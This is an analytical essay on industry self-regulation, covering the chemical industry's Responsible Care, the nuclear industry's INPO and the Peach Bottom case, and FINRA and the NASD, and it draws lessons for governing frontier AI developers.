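King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may also have led companies outside it to clean up, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. In that case, comparing members with non-members understates what the code achieved, because it was improving both groups. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But it would be odd for a code to succeed this way, since its members would have responded less than companies that had never promised to improve.

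### Dealing with self-selection

The obvious objection to this research is that companies chose whether to join. If companies with persistent pollution problems joined because of them, members would look worse than non-members even if the code was helping.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) with more data, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables. This means they looked for a factor that made a company more likely to join but was otherwise unrelated to how much a particular plant polluted, then used only the differences in membership that this factor explained.

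For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. If a company joins because its Ohio plant has angered the neighbors, its Texas plant enters the program too, for reasons unrelated to the Texas plant. For the full sample, they used the rate of participation in the company's line of business and whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. A company that joined the association in 1980, perhaps for the lobbying, could not have done so to hide behind the code, because the code had not been written yet.

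Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for a plant's output, rose by 15.1 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so members' plants were not necessarily polluting more than before. At that pace, a plant that pollutes 15.9 percent more than its equivalent is about three and a half years behind it.

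This is a stronger result than King and Lenox's, since it implies that joining made companies worse. A likely mechanism is moral hazard, with membership relieving some of the pressure on companies to improve. But the method depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. A company with careless managers may have trouble at both its Ohio and Texas plants, in which case the Ohio plant is not a valid instrument. Companies that were in the association before 1989 may also own older plants, which are harder to clean up. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' emissions than that it increased them by a sixth.

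### Does the threat of expulsion keep polluters out?

If the missing penalty was the problem, a program that expels members should attract better companies. Lenox and Nash examined this question in 2003 by comparing four trade association programs. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members.

Responsible Care probably did attract polluters, given what King and Lenox found about its membership. Nash charts four programs from the same industries by how they monitored and punished members around 2000:

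| Program | Needed for membership? | Outside check | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Yes | Optional | Naming laggards to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Mandatory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile manufacturers) | No | None yet | Peer pressure |

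The forestry program could expel members, but its outside checks were optional. If it attracted cleaner firms, a credible threat of expulsion may deter polluters even when auditors don't visit every member, because a company with something to hide can't be sure that nobody will find it.

However, the programs also differed in other ways. The forestry code mainly covered how companies manage land, so the association presumably would not expel many of them over a paper mill's emissions. The textile program was optional, and only about a third of the association's members took part. Those members tended to supply clothing brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes, so they had a commercial reason to join that a bulk chemical maker lacked. Associations may also find it easier to expel polluting members when most of the others are already fairly clean.

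Expulsion makes membership a more credible sign of low pollution, because fewer polluters are members, but polluters that stay out keep polluting. Comparing which companies join cannot show whether members behave better afterwards.

### What emissions data miss

Defenders of Responsible Care can reply that only one of its six codes was about preventing pollution. King and Lenox chose emissions because they could measure them. They left accidents out because accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of a single firm.

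Howard and colleagues, whose work Nash describes, studied 16 mid-sized member companies in 1995 and sorted them into four groups. "Drifters" did little except write down what they already did. "Promoters" used the program mainly for publicity, "adopters" used it to improve their practices, and "leaders" put substantial money and senior managers' time into it. One would expect roughly this range from a code that lets each company move at its own pace.

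At nearly all of the companies, employees had become more involved with the communities around their plants, and the company had become more demanding of the distributors that carried and resold its chemicals. All 16 had set up audits of their carriers' safety practices, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. So members were willing to punish other companies, even though their association had expelled nobody. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. A manufacturer loses little by dropping a distributor, and the two don't sit together on the association's board.

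The more serious challenge to this view comes from a study of accidents by the same two economists who produced the 15.9 percent estimate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they used the regulatory pressure each firm faced over its pollution, which should affect whether it joined but not whether its plants had accidents. They found that members had fewer accidents than they would have had outside the program.

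Both studies covered the same program over the same period, when it expelled no members. The code seems to have helped with accidents but not with emissions, which suggests that a code without penalties does not always fail.

The deterrence condition suggests why. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and stops production, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people who live nearby. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of their research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, puts the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company that learns from its competitors how to avoid an explosion may save money by following their advice, in which case the association doesn't need to threaten it with penalties. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both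 results. It also narrows the view to the more defensible claim that codes without penalties fail where compliance costs a company more than it gains.

### What investors believed

Barnett and King's study of share prices also supports the code, since one company's accident hurt the others' share prices less after the industry adopted Responsible Care. The companies had wanted to stop being hurt by one another's accidents, and by this measure the code helped.

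Critics reply that investors may simply have believed the advertising, since the code seems to have improved the industry's reputation over the same years in which it failed to improve its members' emissions. King and Lenox had warned of this. Fishermen who overfish lose the fish, but a chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly through its reputation, so a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution.

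But the accident study makes this answer less convincing. Barnett and King measured how investors reacted to accidents, which the code seems to have helped with. Investors may have concluded, correctly, that an explosion at one company was weaker evidence of risk at another than it used to be. Or they may have cared only about regulation, and judged that Congress was less likely to punish an industry that could cite its own code. We can't tell which explanation is right from share prices alone.

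### After the association required certification

The association eventually changed the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a student newspaper's report on the research, quotes an e-mail from Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care. In the quoted passages, he did not dispute the findings, but wrote that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system that year and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to get certificates from independent third parties.

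The researchers may deserve some of the credit. The Environmental Protection Agency funded their work with a $236,390 grant, and in the agency's record of the project, *Voluntary Environmental Standards*, they wrote that the work was already influencing how the association managed the program. King later recalled, in the Tuck School of Business summary, that the industry resisted at first, then changed the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system to discipline and help companies that fell short.

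There were other reasons for certification too. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, members' performance had leveled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the program little recognition and called for independent oversight. As regulation expanded, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements also fell, from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002. Members argued heatedly over certification before they accepted it.

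Two studies have tested whether the new certification requirement worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and used the requirement's introduction to estimate how certification changed members' emissions relative to those of plants outside the program. Like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, they used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. They found no statistically discernible effect on average.

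In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. They took the change in members' accidents after certification became mandatory and subtracted the change among non-members. The average effect of mandatory certification on the likelihood and severity of accidents was also statistically insignificant.

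These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that auditing would be enough, but they have several possible explanations. Three quarters of the code was already law by 2002, so certifiers were largely checking things that regulators also required of non-members, which left members less room to outperform them. A certificate for a management system may also show only that a company has the right procedures. For accidents, a statistically insignificant result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious accidents are so rare that a useful reduction could be hard to detect.

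Another possibility is that the view is right and certification failed because it improved monitoring without adding a penalty that companies feared. King mentions a disciplinary system, but the two studies tested the effect of certification, not of any punishment that followed it. If no company expected to lose its membership over a bad audit, the deterrence condition predicts that better audits would change little.

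King is more optimistic, and writes that recent research suggests the reforms had a positive effect. He cites a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Terlaak, which reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. This is a good sign for the program, but the article came out in the year that certification became mandatory, so it can hardly have measured the effect of certification.

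The evidence on the reformed program is thin. The two evaluations share two authors, cover one industry in one country, and stop in 2010, about five years after the reform.

### Other industries

This research provides strong evidence that Responsible Care in the 1990s did not get its members to cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and good evidence that it attracted polluters. But no researcher has been able to study Responsible Care with regular expulsions, so nobody knows whether penalties would have fixed it. The four-program comparison comes closest to answering that question, but it only examines which companies join.

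King and Lenox caution that they studied a single case, and some features of the chemical industry probably made it a hard one. Its trade association had well over 100 members, so a company could lag for years without most of its peers noticing or caring. Companies in a smaller group can watch each other more closely, so shame might work better in the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, than it did among chemical companies. If the accident result is right, an unenforced code may be useful against failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, such as the theft of its own trade secrets, but much less useful against those that mainly hurt outsiders.

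The chemical industry's performance was easy to measure because a federal law made thousands of plants report the same figures to the public Toxics Release Inventory every year, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox doubt that anyone could do a similar study in many other industries. Without the inventory, people would have had to judge Responsible Care by its members' signed self-assessments and the association's own totals, and it might well have seemed successful. AI companies publish no comparable figures on the security of their models or on near misses during testing, so if an AI code failed in the same way, the failure could go unnoticed for longer.

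King and Lenox end by suggesting that effective penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to act on what they find. These could be regulators, certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish the results. Their example is American nuclear power, where a federal agency could shut down a plant. That industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation had reduced competition between them.

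## The view that firms with a shared reputation police one another: nuclear power

American chemical companies knew that an accident at one of them hurt the others, yet their association expelled nobody. American nuclear utilities had the same problem but set up a much stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partially melted down, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and grades their plants and shows every grade to all the utilities' chief executives.

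*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) makes the best argument for this arrangement. It describes an industry in which a utility could run its own reactors perfectly and still be ruined by an accident at another company's plant. Rees writes that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, each had a selfish reason to care how the worst plant in the country was run, and they united against what he calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

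Even when utilities share a reputation, each would rather have another utility confront the worst performer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoids this free-riding problem by paying a permanent staff to do it.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO has far more money and expertise than most industry bodies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies, put its 2010 budget at $99 million. Utilities pay according to how many reactors they own, which came to a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

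In 2010, INPO inspected every site every two years. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people five to six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that inspection only, and took what they learned back to their own plants. The team watched how crews operated the plant, including in a simulator, and examined training, maintenance and whether managers fixed known problems. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat ticking boxes as the goal.

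INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of plants got a 1 and most of the others a 2. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives, of whom there were 26 in 2010, into a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants that got a 1 in front of everyone.

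Executives seem to take this seriously. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at his nuclear station but less so at two of his coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010). Other chief executives may also offer to lend a struggling plant some of their own staff, which is easier to accept than a reprimand and probably does more good.

Nuclear plant owners insure against damage and lost production at their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that serves the industry. A bad grade also costs a utility money, because NEIL can read the grades at INPO's office and charges well-graded plants less. A utility that resigned from INPO would have to tell NEIL and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility has ever resigned, and the National Commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly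 discuss ending the insurance of any that did. *V*, the value of membership, is far larger than it was for a chemical company, because a utility that resigned might be unable to insure its reactors.

INPO keeps its assessments from the public and removes the site's name before sharing lessons from inspections with other plants. However, it meets four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, and notifies the agency of serious problems at particular plants. Ellis, who was INPO's president in 2010, lists confidentiality alongside tough language and numerical grades as a means of holding plants accountable. Inspectors can write more bluntly when they know their reports won't become public.

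### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this view took place at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter to a committee of the utility's board describing the plant's history. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC. The letter gives INPO's account, but in his covering note Austin accepted that senior management was responsible and did not dispute the main facts.

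INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to correct poor work. INPO returned early, in December 1985, found standards "unacceptably low", and gave the plant a rating of 5. Management was defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again, sent a team to check on progress, and met him privately in April 1986.

In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over errors by its operators, and described their attitude as generally complacent. INPO inspected again that October, saw some improvement, and raised the grade to a 4.

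Late in 1986 the utility hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the operating shifts to make the crews more professional. The engineers saw operators behaving badly and told management. When nothing improved, they told the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that on March 24, 1987, the agency received a report of operators sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

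INPO then focused on the executives. It formed a panel of industry advisers at the chief executive's request, but in August the utility sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well get the NRC's approval to restart, but that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and any improvements were unlikely to last. In September, INPO inspected the plant again and gave it another 5. When its team presented the findings from the inspection and a visit to headquarters, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized.

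In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, then gave in. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and others when licensed operators played video games or had rubber band fights.

Pate's letter followed on January 11. In it he called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he held the company's leadership responsible and pointed out that nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced consequences for it. INPO asked the company to give copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, and sent a copy for each board member.

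By March the board had acted. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) reported that the chief executive would retire in April and that his successor would come from another utility. The new head of nuclear operations had been on loan from a third utility. The NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC had also proposed smaller fines for 33 present or former operators, the agency's first civil penalties on individual operators.

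### Who made Philadelphia Electric change?

The NRC acted on a report of sleeping operators when it ordered Peach Bottom shut down. In his own letter, Pate credits the General Electric engineers with making that report. By the time of the shutdown order, INPO had been warning the company for more than two years. The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power and writes that INPO's concerns prompted the order, but the documents from the time don't support that.

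The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one, so either INPO became stricter afterwards or someone other than INPO has to order the shutdown.

INPO's inspections also missed the sleeping. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that it had gone on for at least five months before the shutdown, so it had started by about the end of October 1986, roughly when INPO was raising the plant's grade. Inspectors who visit for two weeks will have trouble finding out what a night shift does when they are not there.

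However, the NRC's $200,000 fine had worked no better than INPO's grades, and the NRC too had learned about the sleeping from a tip. But the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, modifications to the plant and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That gave directors who had tolerated bad grades for two years a strong reason to take INPO's letter seriously.

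INPO added something that the NRC might not have. It worried that the agency would accept a plan that left the same executives in charge, and it knew enough about other utilities to tell the board that the company's excuses were poor. So peer pressure failed while the plant was making money but helped once the government had closed it. I would be wary of generalizing too far from this case, because peer pressure is least likely to leave a public record when it works quietly. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president told the National Commission that INPO had persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them during its first 15 years. If so, Peach Bottom makes INPO look weaker than it was. But the article doesn't name the plants, and those companies also knew that the NRC could close their plants.

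### What happened to performance

The industry's record has improved greatly since 1980. According to the same testimony, a typical reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91 percent in 2010. Over the same period, automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

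It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they could with chemical companies. The NRC also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned from experience anyway. Output is a poor measure of safety by itself because it also depends on demand for electricity.

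*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model is helpful evidence, but it can't fully replace a comparison group.

The utilities also had a good commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Avoiding seven a year would save $70 million per reactor, many times what a utility paid INPO for each reactor in 2010. Much of what INPO asks for may therefore have a negative *c* in the deterrence condition, like the accident prevention that seems to have worked in Responsible Care. INPO's success would then be weaker evidence that peers can make a company do something that loses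 it money.

### The price of secrecy

People who live near a nuclear plant can't find out its INPO grade, so they have to trust that the NRC knows what INPO knows and acts on it. Public Citizen, a campaign group, obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen may have counted as failures what an engineer would call differences in emphasis, but outsiders couldn't easily check because the reports were confidential.

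Another danger is that the regulator will rely on inspections the public can't see. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, though the NRC had sometimes decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry.

The question has become more pressing now that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has justified many of the agency's changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The chair also called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right about the safety culture, but the best evidence for it is in INPO's files. If Peach Bottom is any guide, utilities that no longer expected the NRC to act would also care less about INPO's grades.

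### Conditions that helped

Nuclear power was unusually well suited to peer discipline. Utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so an inspector from another company had little to gain from stealing ideas or exaggerating problems. Their plants stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs. A few dozen executives controlled all the plants, and one federal agency could close any of them. The National Commission thought that oil companies, which were more numerous and kept trying new technology in new places, would need a modified version of the nuclear industry's system.

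The nuclear industry became cohesive only after Three Mile Island. Rees's description of utilities as islands is about the years before the accident. So an industry doesn't have to start out cohesive for its firms to police one another, though it may need a very bad scare first.

New reactor companies are now testing how much INPO depends on these conditions. Many are startups with novel designs, and they want to build quickly. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to rules developed for large plants, which is a fair point about a very small reactor. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they haven't seen the savings that persuaded the older utilities. But TerraPower joined INPO in July, according to Nuclear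 News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

### Would it work for AI?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, argues for something like INPO in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He wants AI companies to evaluate one another's frontier models before release, share safety information, agree on limits for dangerous capabilities, and submit to independent audits. He thinks the companies are already hostages of one another, and notes that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979 after a failure at one plant.

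The incidents of 2026 give this some support, since the White House Accord that followed applied the same demands to all six signatories, regardless of their records. But those demands were mild. Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, and no AI company has yet had to fear anything like that because of a rival's mistake.

Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI. When a utility closed a reactor for repairs, it lost money, but most of its customers could not switch suppliers. A frontier developer that delays a model may lose customers and researchers to whoever releases first. Inspectors borrowed from its rivals could also learn its methods, exaggerate its problems to slow it down, or go easy on it in the hope that their own employers would be treated the same way. An AI body could use only permanent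 staff instead, but it would then have to hire people whom the developers badly want for themselves.

Technical differences between AI and nuclear power are only a partial obstacle to INPO-style inspections, because INPO spends much of its time on how people run a plant, such as whether managers act on warnings. AI models do change much faster than reactors, and Bhardwaj concedes that model weights are easier to hide than nuclear facilities. But inspectors could still ask who watches an AI developer's agents during tests, who can stop a test, and what happened after the last near miss. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they could have asked who at OpenAI had seen the warning signs beforehand.

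The Frontier Model Forum is small enough for its members' chief executives to question one another, as INPO's do, but unlike INPO, it has gaps in its membership. xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong to it, so it couldn't enforce standards on some of its members' rivals.

Insurance for AI developers would need a different design from NEIL's, which covers damage to the owner's own plant. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in was another company, so an insurer would have to cover harm to outsiders to give developers the right incentive. It would also have to see the inspectors' findings. Finally, developers would have to need the insurance, and companies as rich as Google and Microsoft may not.

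Bhardwaj wants the state to act as a "background enforcer", and warns that private coordination without public authority can turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise. William Reilly, who co-chaired the National Commission, wanted the same arrangement for oil. He told reporters that a body like INPO should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). No American agency licenses frontier developers as the NRC licenses reactors. A developer that got the worst grade from its peers could carry on, as Philadelphia Electric did in 1986, with less reason to expect a regulator to order it to stop.

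## The view that self-regulation works with government behind it: finance

American brokerage firms can't ignore their industry's self-regulatory organization the way Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO, because they must register with it before they can do securities business with the public. That organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private nonprofit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, supervises FINRA and can overrule it. Defenders of this arrangement say it combines the industry's expertise with penalties that no voluntary body could impose. The history of this arrangement is a good test of that claim, because the government has supervised the industry's self-regulators much more closely at some times than at others.

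### How FINRA works

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 people registered to work for them. FINRA spent $1.7 billion in 2025, more than 500 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. Regulatory fees, which member firms have to pay, supplied 60 percent of its operating revenue. The rest came from charges for services such as qualification exams and from exchanges and other regulators that hire FINRA, with no taxpayer money. Because firms can't resign and stop paying, FINRA can enforce rules they dislike without losing their fees.

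Representatives of member firms and the public sit on FINRA's Board of Governors. The board approves the budget and authorizes each proposed rule before FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA sets its operating budget as if it will collect no fines. The board can spend fine money only on purposes such as inspection technology and investor education, so FINRA's staff don't need to find violations to get paid.

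A case can begin with a routine examination, a customer's complaint or an odd pattern in trading data. In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and processed an average of 885 billion market events a day. It is moving some lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, though it will monitor them in between (FINRA, 2026).

A firm accused of a violation can settle without admitting it. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026) describes a settlement from November 2026. FINRA said the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without good reason to think it knew who the customers were. More than 50 customers had sent in a photo of a scenic landscape instead of identification. One account set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation over about 18 months,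 and the firm failed to investigate it promptly.

Those findings are about what the firm did, whereas the chemical distributors' auditors had mostly checked whether a company had written a procedure. But FINRA was slow, fining the firm almost seven years after the problems began in 2020.

If a firm contests the charges, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

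The table gives the penalties for recent years. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 from its financial report and its report on fines, which may count some items differently. Disgorgement is improperly gained money that a violator has to give up.

| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended | Fines and disgorgement ($ million) |
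|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 | 60.7 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 | 97.9 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 | 64.4 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 | 103.2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 | 75.6 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 | 77.6 |

FINRA expelled only 20 firms in these six years, but it barred 1,289 people from the industry. None of the chemical or AI arrangements has a penalty for individuals. Such a penalty is useful because a manager who is willing to let the firm pay a fine may be much more careful when his own career is at stake.

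The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that enforcement has fallen steadily over the past decade, and links the latest drop to Washington's reduced emphasis on regulation. Without a single $26 million fine on Robinhood, total fines in 2025 would have been 15 percent lower than in 2024, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

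These figures measure what FINRA does, not how well firms behave. Fewer cases could mean that firms have improved or that FINRA has become more lenient. Every firm has to belong, as in nuclear power, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The best evidence about whether the model works comes from cases where it failed.

### How the government's role grew

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges much freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", in the hope of never using it. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, uses this image to describe how the government's role grew over the following decades.

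Dealers also traded many stocks outside the exchanges, directly with one another, in the over-the-counter market. Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 mainly to provide a way to regulate these dealers, and the following year the dealers organized the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor.

Douglas's shotgun was hard to use. Before 1975, the SEC could generally respond to a failing self-regulator only by ending its registration or by writing rules itself. An exchange that loses its registration can no longer operate as a national exchange, which is far too severe a penalty for ordinary lapses in enforcement. In the deterrence condition, *S* was enormous but *p* was close to zero. The SEC moved against the San Francisco Mining Exchange in 1966 for repeatedly failing to enforce the law, but such cases were rare.

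The SEC had reason to want better ways to oversee the self-regulators. Its Special Study of 1963 found dealers failing to honor their quoted prices, trading ahead of their customers, and secretly cooperating while appearing to compete. In 1975 Congress let the SEC approve or review more of the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions, and change their rules. The SEC could also impose milder penalties on them. In 1989 it censured the Chicago Board Options Exchange for failing to enforce some of its rules, and in 1992 the Midwest Clearing Corporation settled with the SEC and paid $2 million.

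A brokerage firm could still generally operate without joining a self-regulator, so it could escape discipline by resigning. Congress closed this gap in 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer in the Washington Examiner.

### What the NASD knew about Nasdaq

By 1990 the NASD had compulsory membership and a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the SEC had a full range of powers over it. The NASD still neglected to police Nasdaq, the stock market it also ran, as a long SEC report detailed in August 1996.

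Trading on Nasdaq depended on market makers, firms that quoted one price at which they would buy a stock and a higher one at which they would sell it. The spread between the two prices was essentially their profit. Quotes moved in eighths of a dollar, but the SEC found that market makers avoided the odd eighths for many stocks. They would quote $20¼ or $20½ but not $20⅛ or $20⅜, so the spread was always at least a quarter of a dollar. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them before the quotes moved would lose $250 with a spread of a quarter, compared with $125 with a spread of an eighth.

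Market makers who narrowed the spread got telephone calls complaining about it, and some of their peers refused to trade with them. Rees described the same kind of peer discipline in nuclear power, and here it seems to have been quite effective without any inspectors or written penalties. But the market makers were enforcing wide spreads, which made money for them and cost their customers money. They put much less pressure on one another to honor their quotes or report their trades on time.

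The NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed a letter from the New York Stock Exchange claiming that Nasdaq's spreads were wider than its own. One committee member called the pricing practice an "ethic" of the market, and two others said that a dealer who broke the spread could expect phone calls about it. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for a traders' trade association. Members of the NASD's legal and market surveillance staff attended the meeting, but the NASD did not investigate.

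Two years later, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The memo went to the NASD's top management, which again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported the phone complaints in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

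In May 1994, the press reported on a study by two economists, Christie and Schultz, that suggested tacit collusion among market makers. The NASD publicly denied collusion and sponsored research to discredit the study. That October the Los Angeles Times published a series on Nasdaq, and by November the SEC had opened its own investigation. SEC staff spent more than 18 months investigating and reviewed thousands of hours of taped telephone calls, according to the appendix to the SEC's report.

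The Justice Department also investigated and found no evidence that all of the market makers had expressly agreed on the practice. The SEC acknowledged that dealers do not necessarily break the law by quoting similar prices. But it mainly faulted the NASD for never trying to find out whether its members were breaking the rules, despite strong signs of a problem.

### Why the NASD did not act

The market makers largely controlled the body that was supposed to police them. Their firms held a majority on the committees that ran Nasdaq and on those that handled discipline, and they held every seat on the subcommittee that studied spreads. NASD staff also needed permission from a committee of industry members to bring a disciplinary case, so the industry could veto prosecutions.

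The NASD also thought of its members as customers. It asked firms to rate the examiners who inspected them. After a disciplinary case in 1992, a senior executive praised the staff for the service they had given "our market maker customers and the individual investor". Because the NASD both ran and policed a stock market, it worried that wide spreads would drive companies to the New York Stock Exchange. It treated the spreads mainly as a commercial problem and tried to solve it by urging dealers to narrow them.

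The NASD was capable of vigorous enforcement. It put substantial resources into pursuing firms that traded heavily through its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at market makers' quoted prices. Market makers disliked these firms. The NASD listed a special telephone number for reporting violations of the system's rules, and a New York committee made up largely of people from market-making firms delayed membership applications from new firms that seemed likely to use the system. These delays were a serious abuse because firms could not do business without joining the NASD.

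The NASD pursued market makers much less vigorously. Between 1991 and 1994 it brought at most two formal cases a year for refusing to honor quotes against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included most of the big firms. In 1995 it brought 13. The SEC attributed the increase to the NASD having learned that the SEC was concerned.

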